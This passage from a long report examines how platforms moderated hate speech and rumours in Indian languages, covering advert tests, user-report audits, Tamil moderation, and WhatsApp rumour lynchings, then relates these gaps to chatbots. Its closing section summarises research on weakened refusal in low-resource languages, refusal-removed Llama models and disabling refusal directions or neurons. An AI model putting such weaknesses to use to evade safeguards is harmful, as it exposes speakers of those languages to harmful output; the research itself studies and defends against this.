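Meta caught some of the adverts in a similar test two months later. Between 8 and 13 May 2024, during the election, the campaign group Ekō and its partner India Civil Watch International submitted 22 adverts in English, Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and Kannada. The adverts combined AI-generated images with hate speech against Muslims, incitement to violence or election disinformation. According to Ekō's *As India election underway, Meta approves series of violent, inflammatory, Islamophobic AI-generated*, Meta approved 14 of them within 24 hours. It rejected five for hate speech or incitement, and the other three because they might count as political adverts, which only accounts with a confirmed identity may run. The testers withdrew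 the approved adverts before publication.

Meta blocked 8 of the 22 adverts, or 36%, but recognised the harm in only 5, or 23%. An advertiser with an authorised account might have got the other three through. Besides breaking the hate-speech rules, several of the 14 approved adverts concerned parties or voting machines and came from new accounts outside India that had no authorisation to run political adverts. The testers had also scheduled the adverts for the "silence period", the 48 hours before polling when Indian election rules forbid campaign advertising.

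Ekō did not break the results down by language, so they don't show whether Kannada adverts passed more easily than English ones. A breakdown would have been useful because Meta, in its reply to the leaks, listed hate-speech classifiers for Hindi and Bengali but not for Gujarati or Kannada. The test also can't show whether Meta did better than YouTube, since the two sets of adverts were different and calls for violence may be easier to spot than false voting rules.

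In reply, Meta asked for details of any content that broke its rules. It said it removes such content when it finds it, that advertisers are responsible for obeying the law, and that India's Election Commission has a priority channel for flagging adverts. Meta did not dispute the number of approvals or explain them.

Campaign groups have an interest in publicising failures, but Global Witness also published the American test that YouTube passed, so it doesn't report only bad results. A bigger weakness is that neither Indian test, as its organisers describe it, included harmless adverts for comparison. A platform that rejected every advert mentioning an election would have scored perfectly in both, even though it would also have blocked officials from announcing polling dates.

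The test didn't cover ordinary posts, so the results don't give a miss rate for them. Adverts ought to be easier to screen, because platforms review them before publication and receive far fewer of them. It would therefore be surprising if YouTube missed all 48 adverts but caught most posts making the same claims.

### Posts that researchers reported

Once an ordinary post is up, its removal often depends on a user reporting it. Equality Labs, a South Asian American advocacy group, investigated how Facebook handled such reports in India. For four months in 2018, according to The Wire's *Facebook's Uneven Enforcement of Hate Speech Rules in India*, 20 researchers recorded about 1,000 posts in four Indian languages, reported them through Facebook's normal menus and tracked the replies. They chose posts they judged to be "Tier 1" hate speech, which was grounds for immediate removal under Facebook's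 rules. The team included Muslims, Christians and Dalits, the group at the bottom of the Hindu caste hierarchy.

BuzzFeed News reported in *A Human Rights Group Spent A Year Reporting Hundreds Of Posts* (2019) that 93% of the posts Equality Labs considered violations remained on Facebook. Facebook restored more than 40% of the posts it had removed, after 90 days on average, and most of the restored posts were Islamophobic. If the 93% includes restored posts, Facebook initially removed about 117 of every 1,000 reported posts and later restored about 47 of them.

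The researchers decided for themselves which posts broke the rules, so the 93% may include posts on which Facebook's reviewers reasonably disagreed with them. The restorations suggest that Facebook's own decisions were also inconsistent, unless its rules had changed in the meantime. The researchers deliberately looked for severe examples, so their results don't show how common such posts were. Equality Labs called the research only a small window into the larger problem.

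Other groups that reported content to Facebook had different success rates. Avaaz reported 213 posts and comments about Assam, and Facebook had removed 96 of them, or 45%, by September 2019. The London Story, a foundation in the Netherlands, reported more than 600 Indian pages that it considered hate accounts, and its director, Ritumbra Manuvie, told TIME that Facebook removed only 16. A platform may be more reluctant to remove a whole page than a single comment, and it may treat a report differently when journalists are watching. One video of a preacher urging Hindus to kill Muslims had 1.4 million views, and Facebook deleted it only after TIME asked about it in November 2021. These percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how often Facebook acts on reports from ordinary Indian users.

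Facebook told BuzzFeed News that it removes hate speech as soon as it becomes aware of it, but it took a median of 48 hours to respond to Equality Labs' reports, twice its target of 24. The company also said it had invested in Indian reviewers with local language skills. It had 15,000 people reviewing content worldwide. When BuzzFeed News asked how many of them focused on India or could read its languages, Facebook said only that the team supported most of India's official languages, which doesn't show how many reviewers each language had.

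Users also had trouble finding out what they could report. The Wire notes that Facebook often translated only the headings of its rules into Indian languages and left the rest in English. Someone who reads only Hindi could see that a rule on hate speech existed but not what it covered.

### What users say about reporting

Recent surveys suggest that reporting still often fails. *Analysis of User Behaviour and Awareness of Meta's Content Moderation in India* (Durani, Koirala and colleagues, 2025) is based on 299 responses collected for a research centre at an Indian law university. About 92% of respondents saw posts they considered hateful, harmful or offensive at least a few times a month, and 74% had reported something. Only 35% said that reporting had led Meta to remove or restrict someone's content. Half hadn't noticed any notification about the outcome of their report, so some reports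 may have succeeded without the user knowing.

A person could answer yes after just one successful report out of many, so the 35% can be higher than the share of reports Facebook acts on. Suppose Facebook acts on 7% of reports, roughly the share of posts that stayed down in Equality Labs' audit, and each user files six. If every report has the same independent chance of success, about 35% of users will see at least one succeed. The survey and the audit could therefore both be right.

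Researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation in Washington, studied one Indian language, Tamil, in more depth. For *Moderating Tamil Content on Social Media*, Bhatia and Elswah (2025) surveyed 147 frequent social media users, 138 of them in India, in November and December 2024. They also interviewed 17 people, including reviewers, policy staff at Indian and Western companies, activists and people who post in Tamil for a living.

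About three quarters of the survey respondents had reported content they considered harmful. Of these, 63% said reporting had not helped and the content had stayed up. Over four fifths of all respondents were concerned about hate speech. In early 2025 Meta changed its policy on hateful conduct and planned to rely more on user reports and less on its own software to enforce it. If reports in Tamil mostly fail, this shift in enforcement would remove protection from Tamil speakers without replacing it.

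Neither survey used a random sample. Bhatia and Elswah recruited respondents through the Centre for Internet and Society, a research group in Bangalore, through people they had interviewed and through a Tamil forum on Reddit, and offered each $10. People with links to a digital rights group are probably more likely than most to post about politics, report abuse and have complaints about moderation. The lack of a comparison group is a more basic limit. Durani and colleagues did not separate their results by language, and Bhatia and Elswah did not put the same questions to English speakers. The surveys can show that users are dissatisfied, but English speakers may be just as annoyed, so the results can't measure a coverage gap.

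### How Tamil posts reach a reviewer

Bhatia and Elswah's interviews better show where the process goes wrong. Most of the large American companies whose staff they interviewed applied one set of rules worldwide and hired reviewers mainly to work in English. Software sometimes translated a Tamil post into English before a reviewer saw it, without identifying the original language. In other cases, reviewers received the original and had to use a translation tool themselves. A policy lead at one company said its built-in translation was known to work poorly in India's regional languages.

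Hiring Tamil speakers did not always solve this, because companies often assigned posts at random. A Tamil speaker might review posts from elsewhere while a Tamil post went to someone in Europe or Africa. Another policy lead defended random assignment as a way to apply the rules consistently worldwide. It does reduce the risk that one local team's prejudices decide every case, but reviewers can apply a rule consistently only if they understand the posts. A translation program may turn a caste slur into the neutral name of a community, and a reviewer who doesn't know the text was originally in Tamil has no reason to check.

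A former policy lead told Bhatia and Elswah that the company asked whether it had enough reviewers or classifiers for a language mainly during a crisis, such as violence or criticism in the media. A crisis is a bad time to start, because finding reviewers, labelling posts and training a classifier can take months, while a rumour can spread in a day. Some interviewees did describe emergency classifiers. Smaller forums with Tamil-speaking moderators worked differently, but the large American companies had no similar local arrangement for Tamil.

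Interviewees complained most about caste. A Tamil journalist said that platforms sometimes removed misogynist slurs in Tamil but never caste slurs, whereas a comparable word in Hindi was taken down when reported. This is one person's experience, but it suggests a gap between the two languages. Equality Labs, in a study with a different design, also found that Facebook removed reported posts least often when they concerned caste. Not knowing the slurs is a poor excuse, since volunteers have offered companies lists of them. The Indian technology group Tattle maintains a public list of more than 600 in several languages. Companies would still need reviewers who can tell abuse from a post that quotes it. The same journalist reported threats in Tamil that stayed up, but a screenshot the journalist then posted of the abuse was removed.

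Platforms also removed too much, according to the survey. Of the 147 respondents, 83 said a platform had removed or restricted their content at least once, and most of them described the content as political. When asked why, 55 of the 83 said it was to silence their opinion, 11 gave political reasons, 12 accepted that they had broken the rules, and only one thought the platform did not understand their language.

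Users can't see how a platform reached its decision, so their answers are weak evidence about causes. A bad translation and political pressure can lead to the same brief notice. The two may occur together, as they did in Facebook's handling of the RSS. Staff at Indian and Western companies told Bhatia and Elswah that the companies often complied with government requests to remove content and gave users little notice. A former moderator who had written in both Tamil and English said that criticism of the government received the same treatment in both languages.

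Many of the detailed examples concern Sri Lanka. Interviewees said that platforms had removed newspaper clippings from the 1980s about the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, an armed group defeated in 2009, which some platforms and governments classify as terrorist. They said platforms had also removed photographs of the gloriosa lily, a flower associated with Tamil nationalism, and of shopfronts with the name Prabhakaran, a common name shared by the group's leader. If these accounts are correct, the platforms recognised certain names and symbols but didn't consider why people had posted them. Bhatia and Elswah relied on these accounts and did not check whether each post was lawful or within the platform's rules.

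Facebook admitted wrongly removing political speech in at least one Indian case. A user shared a post accusing Modi and the RSS of threatening Sikhs, and one other user reported it. A human reviewer removed it under the rules on dangerous organisations, and Facebook restricted the account. It then told the user it could not review an appeal because Covid-19 had reduced its capacity. Facebook restored the post and called the removal an error after the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews some of its decisions, selected the case. A single case can't show how often this happens, but the board doesn't review most users' posts.

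### What people who build the software say

*Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025) reports what 22 AI experts said about the problems of detecting harmful content automatically. Six specialised in Tamil and two worked for firms that supply moderation tools for Indian languages. The others worked on languages of Africa or South America.

The Tamil specialists reported that errors occur even before a post reaches a classifier. Language identification tools confuse Tamil mixed with English (often called Tanglish) with similar mixtures of Kannada or Telugu, because the three Indian languages share many related words. Programs for collecting posts often label romanised text as English. Researchers building a Tamil dataset then have to check each post's language by hand, which uses up money meant for labelling hate speech.

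Tamil also builds long words by adding parts to a root. Many language programs split words into pieces based on how often sequences of letters occur together. This works well enough in English, but in Tamil it can split a word in the wrong place, so the root the classifier learned doesn't appear among the pieces. Informal spelling can also make words ambiguous. *Amma* means "mother" and *ama* means "yes", and people may stretch either one to *aammaa*. If spelling-correction software changes *aammaa* to *ama*, a classifier may miss an insult about someone's mother.

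Labelling also requires local knowledge. One team included feminist activists and survivors of harassment, who recognised "shuttlecock" as an insult for Muslim women who wear burqas. An annotator without that knowledge would mark the word as harmless, and the classifier would learn the mistake. Several interviewees therefore argued that more text alone would not solve the problem. They wanted software designed around each language's grammar and paid work for people who speak it. Small firms said that large technology companies often wanted their tools and data only if they were free.

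The interviewees gave concrete examples of how software fails but did not say how often it does. They mentioned models such as Google's mBERT and IndicBERT, from the Indian research group AI4Bharat, which are far smaller than the models behind today's chatbots. The larger models may handle some of these words better. Four interviewees had worked for Meta, OpenAI or TikTok, but all four specialised in Arabic or Swahili. One of them said Meta's trust and safety team prioritised the United States because most revenue came from Western markets. That is consistent with the misinformation budget in the leaked documents, but it is not direct evidence about Tamil.

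The study by Shahid and colleagues isn't a fully independent check on the Tamil study either, because Elswah worked on both and the Internet Society, a non-profit, supported both. Many of the experts would benefit if companies spent more on their languages. That may affect how much money they think the software needs, but it doesn't make them wrong about how the software fails.

Outsiders have also lost some access to data. Interviewees complained that Meta had closed CrowdTangle, a tool for searching public posts, and that TikTok offered research access only in the United States and Europe. Without a large sample of posts, researchers can't estimate how much hate speech exists in Tamil or what share of it a platform removes. They can still submit adverts, report posts they happen to find or interview people, which is largely why these studies are so small.

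### Four pages from Foley Hoag's assessment

A company could give an outside investigator much better access. In 2019 Facebook commissioned an assessment of its effects on human rights in India, which the law firm Foley Hoag carried out. According to Business Standard, the project began in March 2020, was limited by Covid-19 and covered events through June 2021. The firm interviewed more than 40 activists, journalists and other members of civil society. In July 2022, Meta published its own four-page summary but kept the report private.

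The summary acknowledged that Meta's platforms could be connected to serious human rights risks, including incitement to hatred, "caused by third parties". It said Foley Hoag had made recommendations on content moderation, oversight and product design, but TIME found that it did not disclose them. Instead, Meta listed the measures it was already taking, such as hiring more reviewers.

Interviewees raised the most disputed allegation, that Facebook had favoured India's ruling party, but according to the summary the assessors "did not assess or reach conclusions" about it. Human Rights Watch (2022) objected that Meta had not explained this omission. The summary therefore neither confirms nor weakens the evidence about Ankhi Das and T. Raja Singh, although some readers might take the missing conclusion to mean there was no bias.

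Meta said that it had to balance publication against "legitimate security concerns" and that it did not agree with every finding. It later pointed out, in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Response from Meta to allegations about deflecting accountability* (2022), that no other technology company had published anything from an assessment of a single country. That is a fair point about its competitors. Security is also a good reason to withhold the names of interviewees and staff, but a recommendation to hire more Assamese reviewers would be unlikely to endanger anyone. Meta could have removed sensitive passages and published the rest. According to Access Now's *Meta must disclose India's Human Rights Impact Assessment*, the company said in private briefings that it would release nothing more.

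The London Story, which had spoken to the assessors, responded by publishing its own account of Meta's effects in India. Manuvie said the foundation had told Foley Hoag that Facebook helped fringe groups find and hunt interfaith couples, which the summary does not mention. Interviewees can report what they told the assessors, but not what the assessors concluded or whether the assessors saw removal rates for each language. Meta had still not published the full assessment when Bhatia and Elswah's study came out in May 2025.

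## What the killings and riots linked to rumours show

Outside tests can show what a platform fails to remove, but not whether anyone is harmed as a result. The best-known Indian evidence of such harm is a wave of lynchings in 2017 and 2018. After false warnings about child kidnappers spread on WhatsApp and other services, mobs killed people they mistook for kidnappers.

The government kept no tally of these killings, so the counts come from journalists who searched news reports. Between January 2017 and early July 2018, the data journalism outlet IndiaSpend found 69 attacks that killed 33 people. All but eight took place in 2018, according to Business Standard's *Child-lifting rumours caused 69 mob attacks, 33 deaths in last 18 months* (2018), and no evidence of kidnapping emerged in any of them. The BBC's *Social media rumours in India* gives 31 deaths in 23 incidents over two years, counting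 only fatal attacks.

The two counts of deaths are close, but the number of attacks is much less certain. IndiaSpend relied on English-language news and found only four attacks in Maharashtra in the whole period. *Death by Social Media* (Khanna, Ghadyalpatil and Das, 2018) reports 14 incidents there in less than a month. English-language papers probably cover most deaths but miss many non-fatal beatings.

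### From a video to a killing in Rainpada

In May 2018, Sunil Jagtap, a 22-year-old who lived 45 miles from the hamlet of Rainpada in northern Maharashtra, received a video from a friend who worked in a nearby city. It showed dozens of dead children, and a man warned in a Hindi voice-over that outsiders were stealing children for their organs. The children in the video had died in a chemical attack in Syria in 2013.

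Jagtap didn't forward the video, but saw others share it. BuzzFeed News' *Vicious Rumors Spread Like Wildfire On WhatsApp* describes how such videos reached villages where many people could not read. Young people who had left to work or study sent the videos to their villages' WhatsApp groups, and residents without smartphones heard about them from neighbours. In one hamlet six miles from Rainpada, parents stopped going to the fields because they were afraid to leave their children alone.

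On 1 July, five men from a nomadic community that lives mostly on alms got off a bus near Rainpada to visit the weekly market. One of them offered a biscuit to a young girl. A local student stopped the men and questioned them, others joined in, and the questioning turned into a beating. A few villagers locked the men inside the council office to protect them, but the mob broke down the door and killed all five. Police set out from the nearest town just after 11 am and took almost an hour to arrive, according to the Pulitzer Center.

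Lawyers for the accused said their clients had believed the men were kidnappers because of what they saw on WhatsApp. This is plausible, but it also helps the defence. Reports conflict on whether the suspects admitted taking part. BuzzFeed News wrote that each had, while a jailer told the Pulitzer Center's reporter that all denied it. The local police chief pointed out that 26 of the 28 people arrested were aged 20 to 25 and used WhatsApp. That is weak evidence about the cause, since WhatsApp was the most popular app among young people in the area.

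The victims' community also had a bad reputation long before smartphones reached Rainpada. A police officer told Khanna and colleagues that people in Maharashtra routinely treated nomadic groups like theirs as criminals. The video may have made villagers fear strangers, and this older prejudice probably affected which ones.

### Facebook posts in Karbi Anglong

Three weeks earlier, on 8 June, a mob in the Karbi Anglong district of Assam had killed Abhijit Nath and Nilotpal Das, two young men from the city of Guwahati who were visiting a waterfall. The warnings there had spread on Facebook as well as WhatsApp. One resident told Scroll.in that posts about five kidnappers from Bihar had been appearing for two weeks. Locals called the kidnappers *phankodong*, the Karbi word for child lifters. Das had dreadlocks, and The Wire reports that some messages described a gang of long-haired men who dressed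 as women.

Young men in the area had started standing guard at night. The day before the killing, villagers near the waterfall twice chased supposed kidnappers but caught no one. A local restaurant owner said that anyone they caught might also have been killed.

The police chief told Scroll.in that child trafficking in the area was almost non-existent, but government records put the district among the worst in Assam for it. The residents therefore had some reason to fear trafficking, even though the gang was imaginary.

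The Wire reported that later evidence suggested the real cause of the attack may have been a quarrel between the victims and the main accused. The rumour could still explain why so many others joined in. According to News18 (2018), locals told a group of men drinking at a roadside restaurant that a black car was carrying an abducted child, and the men called others to help stop it.

In April 2026, nearly eight years later, a court sentenced 20 people to life in prison. It acquitted 25 others for lack of evidence after several witnesses turned hostile, according to NDTV's *20 Get Life Term In Assam For Lynching 2 Over Child-Lifting Rumour*. The convictions establish who took part but not how much the messages contributed.

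### One rumour in many languages

News18 found the messages in Telugu, Kannada, Tamil, Hindi, Assamese and Gujarati, among other languages, as text and audio. People adapted the messages as they shared them. One template said 400 child traffickers had arrived in the reader's city, and the sender only had to change the city's name. The Tamil version warned specifically about people from north India. In Bengaluru, a message advised readers to tie up any traffickers they found and call the police.

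A rumour could also cross from one language to another. In Bengaluru, a Kannada-speaking city, a mob killed Kalu Ram, a labourer from Rajasthan, in a mostly Tamil neighbourhood. News18 suggests that residents may have heard the rumour from Tamil Nadu first and taken the later messages in Bengaluru as confirmation. In Rainpada, where people speak Marathi, the video had a Hindi voiceover, but viewers could understand the pictures without it.

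One widely shared video, which needed hardly any words, seems to show two men on a motorbike snatching a boy from a street. An advertising firm had made it for a Pakistani charity. In the original, the men bring the boy back and hold up a banner about child kidnapping in Karachi, but someone had cut that ending. Karen Rebelo of BOOM, a fact-checking newsroom in Mumbai, found the full version and published a correction in May 2017, after reports had linked the video to seven deaths in Jharkhand. A year later, the same video caused panic in Tamil Nadu, where a mob killed an elderly woman. Reports also linked it to the two deaths in Assam. Few of the people who later received the video can have seen Rebelo's correction, although it was accurate and early.

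### Why people believed and forwarded the messages

*WhatsApp Vigilantes*, a 2019 London School of Economics study by Banaji, Bhat and colleagues, examined why users passed such messages on. The researchers worked in villages, large cities and places in between in Karnataka, Madhya Pradesh, Maharashtra and Uttar Pradesh. They spoke to about 275 users in interviews and focus groups, interviewed experts such as police and fact-checkers, and examined more than 1,000 messages that users chose to share with them.

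Banaji and colleagues separate two kinds of mob violence. The first is attacks on Muslims, Dalits and other minorities, often over allegations of cow killing. They conclude that in these cases people mostly spread false messages out of prejudice and ideology, and that users skilled with the technology were no less likely to do so. They describe the typical sharer of hateful messages as a technologically literate Hindu man from an upper or middle caste. Women, Muslims, Dalits and people with little technical skill were less likely to forward them.

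The researchers explain the child-kidnapping rumours differently. People forwarded these because they mistrusted strangers and trusted whoever had sent the message. Some thought passing on a warning was a civic duty, and others liked being the first to know local news. Even users who doubted a message often didn't report it, out of respect for the sender. The researchers also mention older users who naively believed what acquaintances sent them, so inexperience played some part.

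IndiaSpend's figures fit this distinction. Muslims made up 88% of the people killed in the cow-related attacks it recorded. It also recorded 33 deaths in attacks over kidnapping rumours. News reports gave the religion of 17 of those victims, of whom 14 were Hindu and 3 were Muslim.

Banaji and colleagues found their participants partly through local organisations and contacts, and had no way to check whether the messages they saw were typical. Their interviews are good evidence of how users explain their behaviour, but don't measure how much prejudice or trust increases the chance of an attack. WhatsApp funded the work through a research award, which is a reason for some caution about the finding that earlier accounts had overestimated the role of communications technology. However, the researchers also say the company should accept responsibility and change the app.

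### Whether WhatsApp caused the violence

Two days after the Rainpada killings, India's information technology ministry said WhatsApp could not "evade accountability and responsibility" for what people sent on it. A senior ministry official later compared the company to a gun manufacturer. Others thought the government was blaming WhatsApp to avoid blame itself. Madrigal (2018), in *India’s Lynching Epidemic and the Problem With Blaming Tech*, argued that long-standing social divisions and government failures had given mobs licence to kill. The Lowy Institute also pointed to how normal vigilante violence had become, including attacks in the name of protecting cows.

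Swaraj Barooah, of the Centre for Internet and Society, asked whether the killings would have been acceptable if the rumours had been true. A false message can explain why a mob thought a stranger was a kidnapper, but not why it thought it should beat a kidnapper to death. Khanna and colleagues note that a government minister had recently put garlands on eight men convicted of lynching a coal trader.

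Rumours also led to violence in India before WhatsApp was common. IndiaSpend recorded the killing of a driver in Patna in 2012 over a suspected kidnapping, and The Times of India mentions a similar lynching in Tamil Nadu in 2015. During the 2012 riots in Assam, threats sent by ordinary text message caused people from north-eastern India to flee cities elsewhere in the country. Open's *Assam 2012* reports that 29,000 left Bangalore in three days.

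WhatsApp made it easier to spread a rumour widely. A group could have up to 256 members, and Sen (2018) writes in *The Dark Side of Social Media* that people forwarded many of the messages to several groups with more than 100 members each. If one person sends a video to five groups of 100 people, and one in 50 recipients does the same, the first step reaches 500 people, the second 5,000 and the third 50,000, assuming no one belongs to more than one of the groups. WhatsApp replied that nine in ten messages went to a single person and that most groups had fewer than ten members. Both accounts can be true, because a rumour can spread mainly through a few large groups.

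The timing is also consistent with WhatsApp having made the violence worse. IndiaSpend found one such attack between 2010 and 2016, eight in 2017 and 61 in 2018 up to 6 July, while cheap mobile data was bringing the app to rural areas. But cow-related violence was also becoming deadlier, and journalists may have reported more attacks once the subject was national news. IndiaSpend's reports attributed 77% of the attacks to false news on social media, but named WhatsApp as the source in only 28%. WhatsApp's true share may be higher, since a reporter might just write "social media".

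A bigger problem is that all these counts include only cases where an attack happened. Nobody knows how many villages received the same messages and had no attack, partly because encryption prevents outsiders from counting the messages. If the rumours reached 10,000 villages, 69 attacks would mean that about one village in 145 turned violent, and if they reached 100,000, about one in 1,450. The smaller that share, the more local conditions or chance must explain the violence. When messages about kidnappers spread in the Medak area of Telangana in February 2024, Telangana Today (2024) reported that villagers were stopping and questioning hawkers and beggars, but mentioned no deaths.

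Actual kidnappings don't explain why some states had more lynchings than others either. The Times of India linked the lynchings to states with many child abductions, but IndiaSpend's comparison with police records mostly contradicts this. Jharkhand had the most deaths from the rumours but ranked 19th for recorded abductions. Uttar Pradesh ranked first but had no attacks in the database. Families don't report every kidnapping to the police, so these rankings are only a rough guide to the real risk.

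A rumour can also gain strength from something people have seen themselves. *How fear, suspicion and WhatsApp rumours led to the Palghar lynching* (Goyal, 2020) describes the days before a mob in Maharashtra killed two Hindu holy men and their driver in April 2020. Stories of thieves targeting children were already circulating when a local woman screamed at a masked man who had opened her door. Villagers searched for the man and found nobody. The killings happened almost two years after WhatsApp limited forwarding in India.

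WhatsApp probably made such attacks more likely by spreading warnings quickly between people who trusted each other, but it seems to have been neither necessary nor sufficient for them. Banaji and colleagues add that mobs used messaging apps to gather people and later to share videos of the violence. Facebook's own researchers found a similar mixture of rumours and calls to violence on WhatsApp around the 2020 Delhi riots.

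### How the police responded

Police arrived too late in Rainpada, but MPR News' *Fake news turns deadly in India* (2018) reports that an officer near Malegaon, also in northern Maharashtra, helped rescue five people from a mob that same month. In Jharkhand, News18 reports, public protests after the first killings made it widely known that the messages were false. Villagers continued to catch supposed kidnappers over the following days, but handed them over to the police.

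Rema Rajeshwari, the police chief of two districts in Telangana, led the most organised response. The BBC's *The Indian policewoman who stopped WhatsApp mob killings* describes how, from March 2018, a constable assigned to each village went door to door, showing people the fake videos and giving out phone numbers. Officers also performed songs and skits about the rumours. One inspector told NDTV that his area had had no incidents.

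The district did have at least one close call. In Gaon Connection's *Fighting new age misinformation war with traditional weapons*, Rajeshwari recalls that police and village elders rescued two women from a mob. Officers in the women's home area sent proof of identity over WhatsApp, and it took three hours to convince the villagers that the women were folk singers.

Rajeshwari's campaign may well have saved lives, but the absence of deaths is weak evidence of this because most of India's more than 700 districts had no recorded lynching of this kind. The rescues are stronger evidence because a mob had already formed. They suggest that prompt policing can stop an attack even when a rumour has spread unchecked.

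Police in many places had little time or staff to counter the rumours. Sen notes that India has one of the world's lowest ratios of police to population. Officials also missed some chances to act early. An investigator in Maharashtra told Khanna and colleagues that no police station in the affected areas had received a complaint about a missing child before the attacks. Police could have announced this while the rumours were spreading. The central government told states to contain the violence on 5 July 2018, more than a year after the killings in Jharkhand. BOOM reported that the home minister maintained that law and order was the states' responsibility.

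### What a classifier could have caught

WhatsApp's encryption prevented it from screening these messages with a classifier in any language, so the lynchings are weak evidence that missing classifiers for Indian languages lead to violence. They are stronger evidence about how quickly rumours spread, how much people trust those who forward them and how slowly officials respond.

The Facebook posts in Assam are a partial exception, because Facebook could read them. It still had no Assamese hate-speech classifier in 2021. Even a good one might have missed a post warning parents that five kidnappers from Bihar were in the area, because such a post contains no slur and threatens nobody. A filter for the word *phankodong* would have flagged the post, but also any police notice saying that the *phankodong* story was false.

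In a 2019 analysis summarised by the Berkman Klein Center (2019), Chinmayi Arun argues for treating the rumours behind the lynchings as incitement to violence rather than as disinformation. A moderator would then judge what a message could lead people to do, instead of finding out whether there are really kidnappers in the area, which may take hours. The Bengaluru message about tying up traffickers might count as incitement, but a plain warning to keep children indoors would be harder to classify, even though it could frighten the same people. The moderator would have to know that similar warnings had already led to killings elsewhere.

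Copies of a known video are easier to find, and a program can match them without understanding any language. Facebook could in principle have matched copies of the Karachi video after BOOM identified it in 2017. WhatsApp would have had to do the matching on users' phones. Barooah suggested a similar approach, a downloadable database of reported content that the app would use to rate the trustworthiness of messages.

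WhatsApp neglected its Indian users in ways unrelated to encryption. Its rules prohibited spreading falsehoods, but Khanna and colleagues found in July 2018 that the rules were available only in English. According to the Pulitzer Center, WhatsApp had more than 200 million users in India but didn't appoint a head of its Indian operations until that November. Many people around Rainpada also didn't get its new label for forwarded messages, because they copied apps from each other's phones and often had old versions. BuzzFeed News checked a dozen phones there and found the latest version on only one.

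## Which causes of the gap apply to language models

At least six causes of the platforms' failures in India could also affect AI chatbots. Facebook needed a separate classifier for each language. Companies spent most where revenue was highest or a crisis had broken out, and their rules left out local harms such as caste abuse. Software handled romanised and code-mixed text poorly. Worldwide averages hid which languages had the weakest protection, and political pressure affected enforcement. WhatsApp's encryption is not among the six because a chatbot's developer can normally read the requests its model answers.

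Each cause has a counterpart in how companies build or sell language models, but some should matter less for the models than they did for the platforms.

### One model for many languages

Facebook extended its classifiers one language at a time, so in 2021 it could have one for Bengali and none for Assamese. A language model uses the same parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for all its languages, so safety training in English may also protect users of Odia. This cause of the gap should therefore be weaker for language models, but how much weaker depends on how well safety training carries over between languages.

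Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested this directly in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They started with 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 that other developers had altered to stop them refusing. They trained both to refuse again, once with only English examples and once with examples in 12 European languages, and then tried 1,400 harmful requests in each language. Before this training, the larger model gave harmful answers to 69% of requests in six lower-resource languages, such as Slovenian and Latvian. English-only training cut that to 9.1%, and training in all 12 languages cut it to 0.8%.

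English examples thus produced most of the reduction in harmful answers but left a gap between languages. After English-only training, the larger model gave almost no harmful answers in English, but still gave them to 19.8% of requests in Slovenian. The 12-language run used 12 times as many examples, so quantity may explain part of its advantage, and the smaller model did slightly worse with 12 languages (6.0%) than with English alone (3.3%). All 12 languages also use the Latin alphabet, so the results may overstate how well the training would work in Tamil or Odia.

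Other researchers have looked for the reason inside models. A model turns each request into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers average the activations for many harmful requests and subtract the average for many harmless ones. The result is called the refusal direction, because adding it to the activations makes a model refuse more and removing it makes the model comply. In 2025 Wang and colleagues found that a refusal direction calculated in one language with good safety training worked in almost every other language they tried.

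Only one of the languages they tested, Yoruba, was clearly low-resource. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the test on one open model with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction almost eliminated harmful answers in Belarusian, but only about halved them in Bashkir and Tajik. Transfer therefore seems to vary in strength, and to be weakest in the languages with the least data.

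*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the English refusal signal survives in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. If *r* is the English refusal direction and *s* is the difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests in Hausa, the surviving share is (*r*·*s*)/(*r*·*r*). A share of 100% would mean that harmful Hausa requests move the model's activations as far along the English direction as harmful English ones do. In models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the share was below 10% for nearly every combination of model and language. The main exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%. These shares describe activations, not answers, so a model might still refuse a Hausa request by some other internal route.

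The languages that do benefit from English training seem to share more neurons with English. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, traced groups of connected neurons that help a model refuse, in English and nine other languages, including Bengali and Nepali. Answers were safer in languages that shared more of these "safety pathways" with English. When the researchers disabled the shared pathways in the open model Qwen3-8B, harmful answers outside English rose from 33% to 92% on one set of requests. Disabling the same number of random pathways changed almost nothing. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) also identifies a small set of shared neurons that largely determines whether a model refuses. According to *One Anchor for All* (2026), training only such shared neurons on English examples improves safety in languages absent from the training.

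The benefit to other languages depends on which language it comes from. *MPO* (2025) describes a method that uses a model's safest language as a guide for the others, and reports no effective improvement when Bengali or Swahili was the guide instead. A developer therefore can't assume that safety training in any one Indian language will protect the rest.

### Spending on the languages that pay

The Tamil interviews suggested that platforms considered a language mainly during a crisis. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) adds that government pressure could have the same effect. A policy lead at an American company called this approach a "coverage model".

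AI developers make similar choices about which languages to write safety examples in and which to test. India's importance to OpenAI should improve safety work in Hindi, and perhaps in a few other large languages. But Facebook had hundreds of millions of Indian users and still did not bring its spending there into line with its spending in the United States. A harmful answer in a private chat is also less likely than a hateful video to become a news story, so AI developers may never face the kind of crisis that made platforms spend more.

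Differences between models suggest that developers' choices matter. According to *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), the success rate of attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba, but Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was slightly safer in Yoruba than in English. A worldwide shortage of Yoruba text can't by itself explain the difference between the two models.

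Bigger models may not close the gap on their own. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), which tests models that handle both text and pictures, finds that larger models are generally safer but that high-resource languages gain more. For example, if harmful answers fell from 20% to 5% in English and from 30% to 20% in Odia, the gap would grow from 10 points to 15. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) finds that size helps in African languages but can't fully replace safety data written by local experts. Unequal spending should therefore remain a cause of the gap, and smaller languages could fall further behind.

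### Rules that leave out caste

Tamil users told Elswah and colleagues that platforms ignored caste abuse because rules written in the United States didn't list caste. A language model's rules are written principles, categories of training examples and instructions to the people who rate its answers. If none of these covers caste, the model may get little practice at recognising caste abuse in any language, including English.

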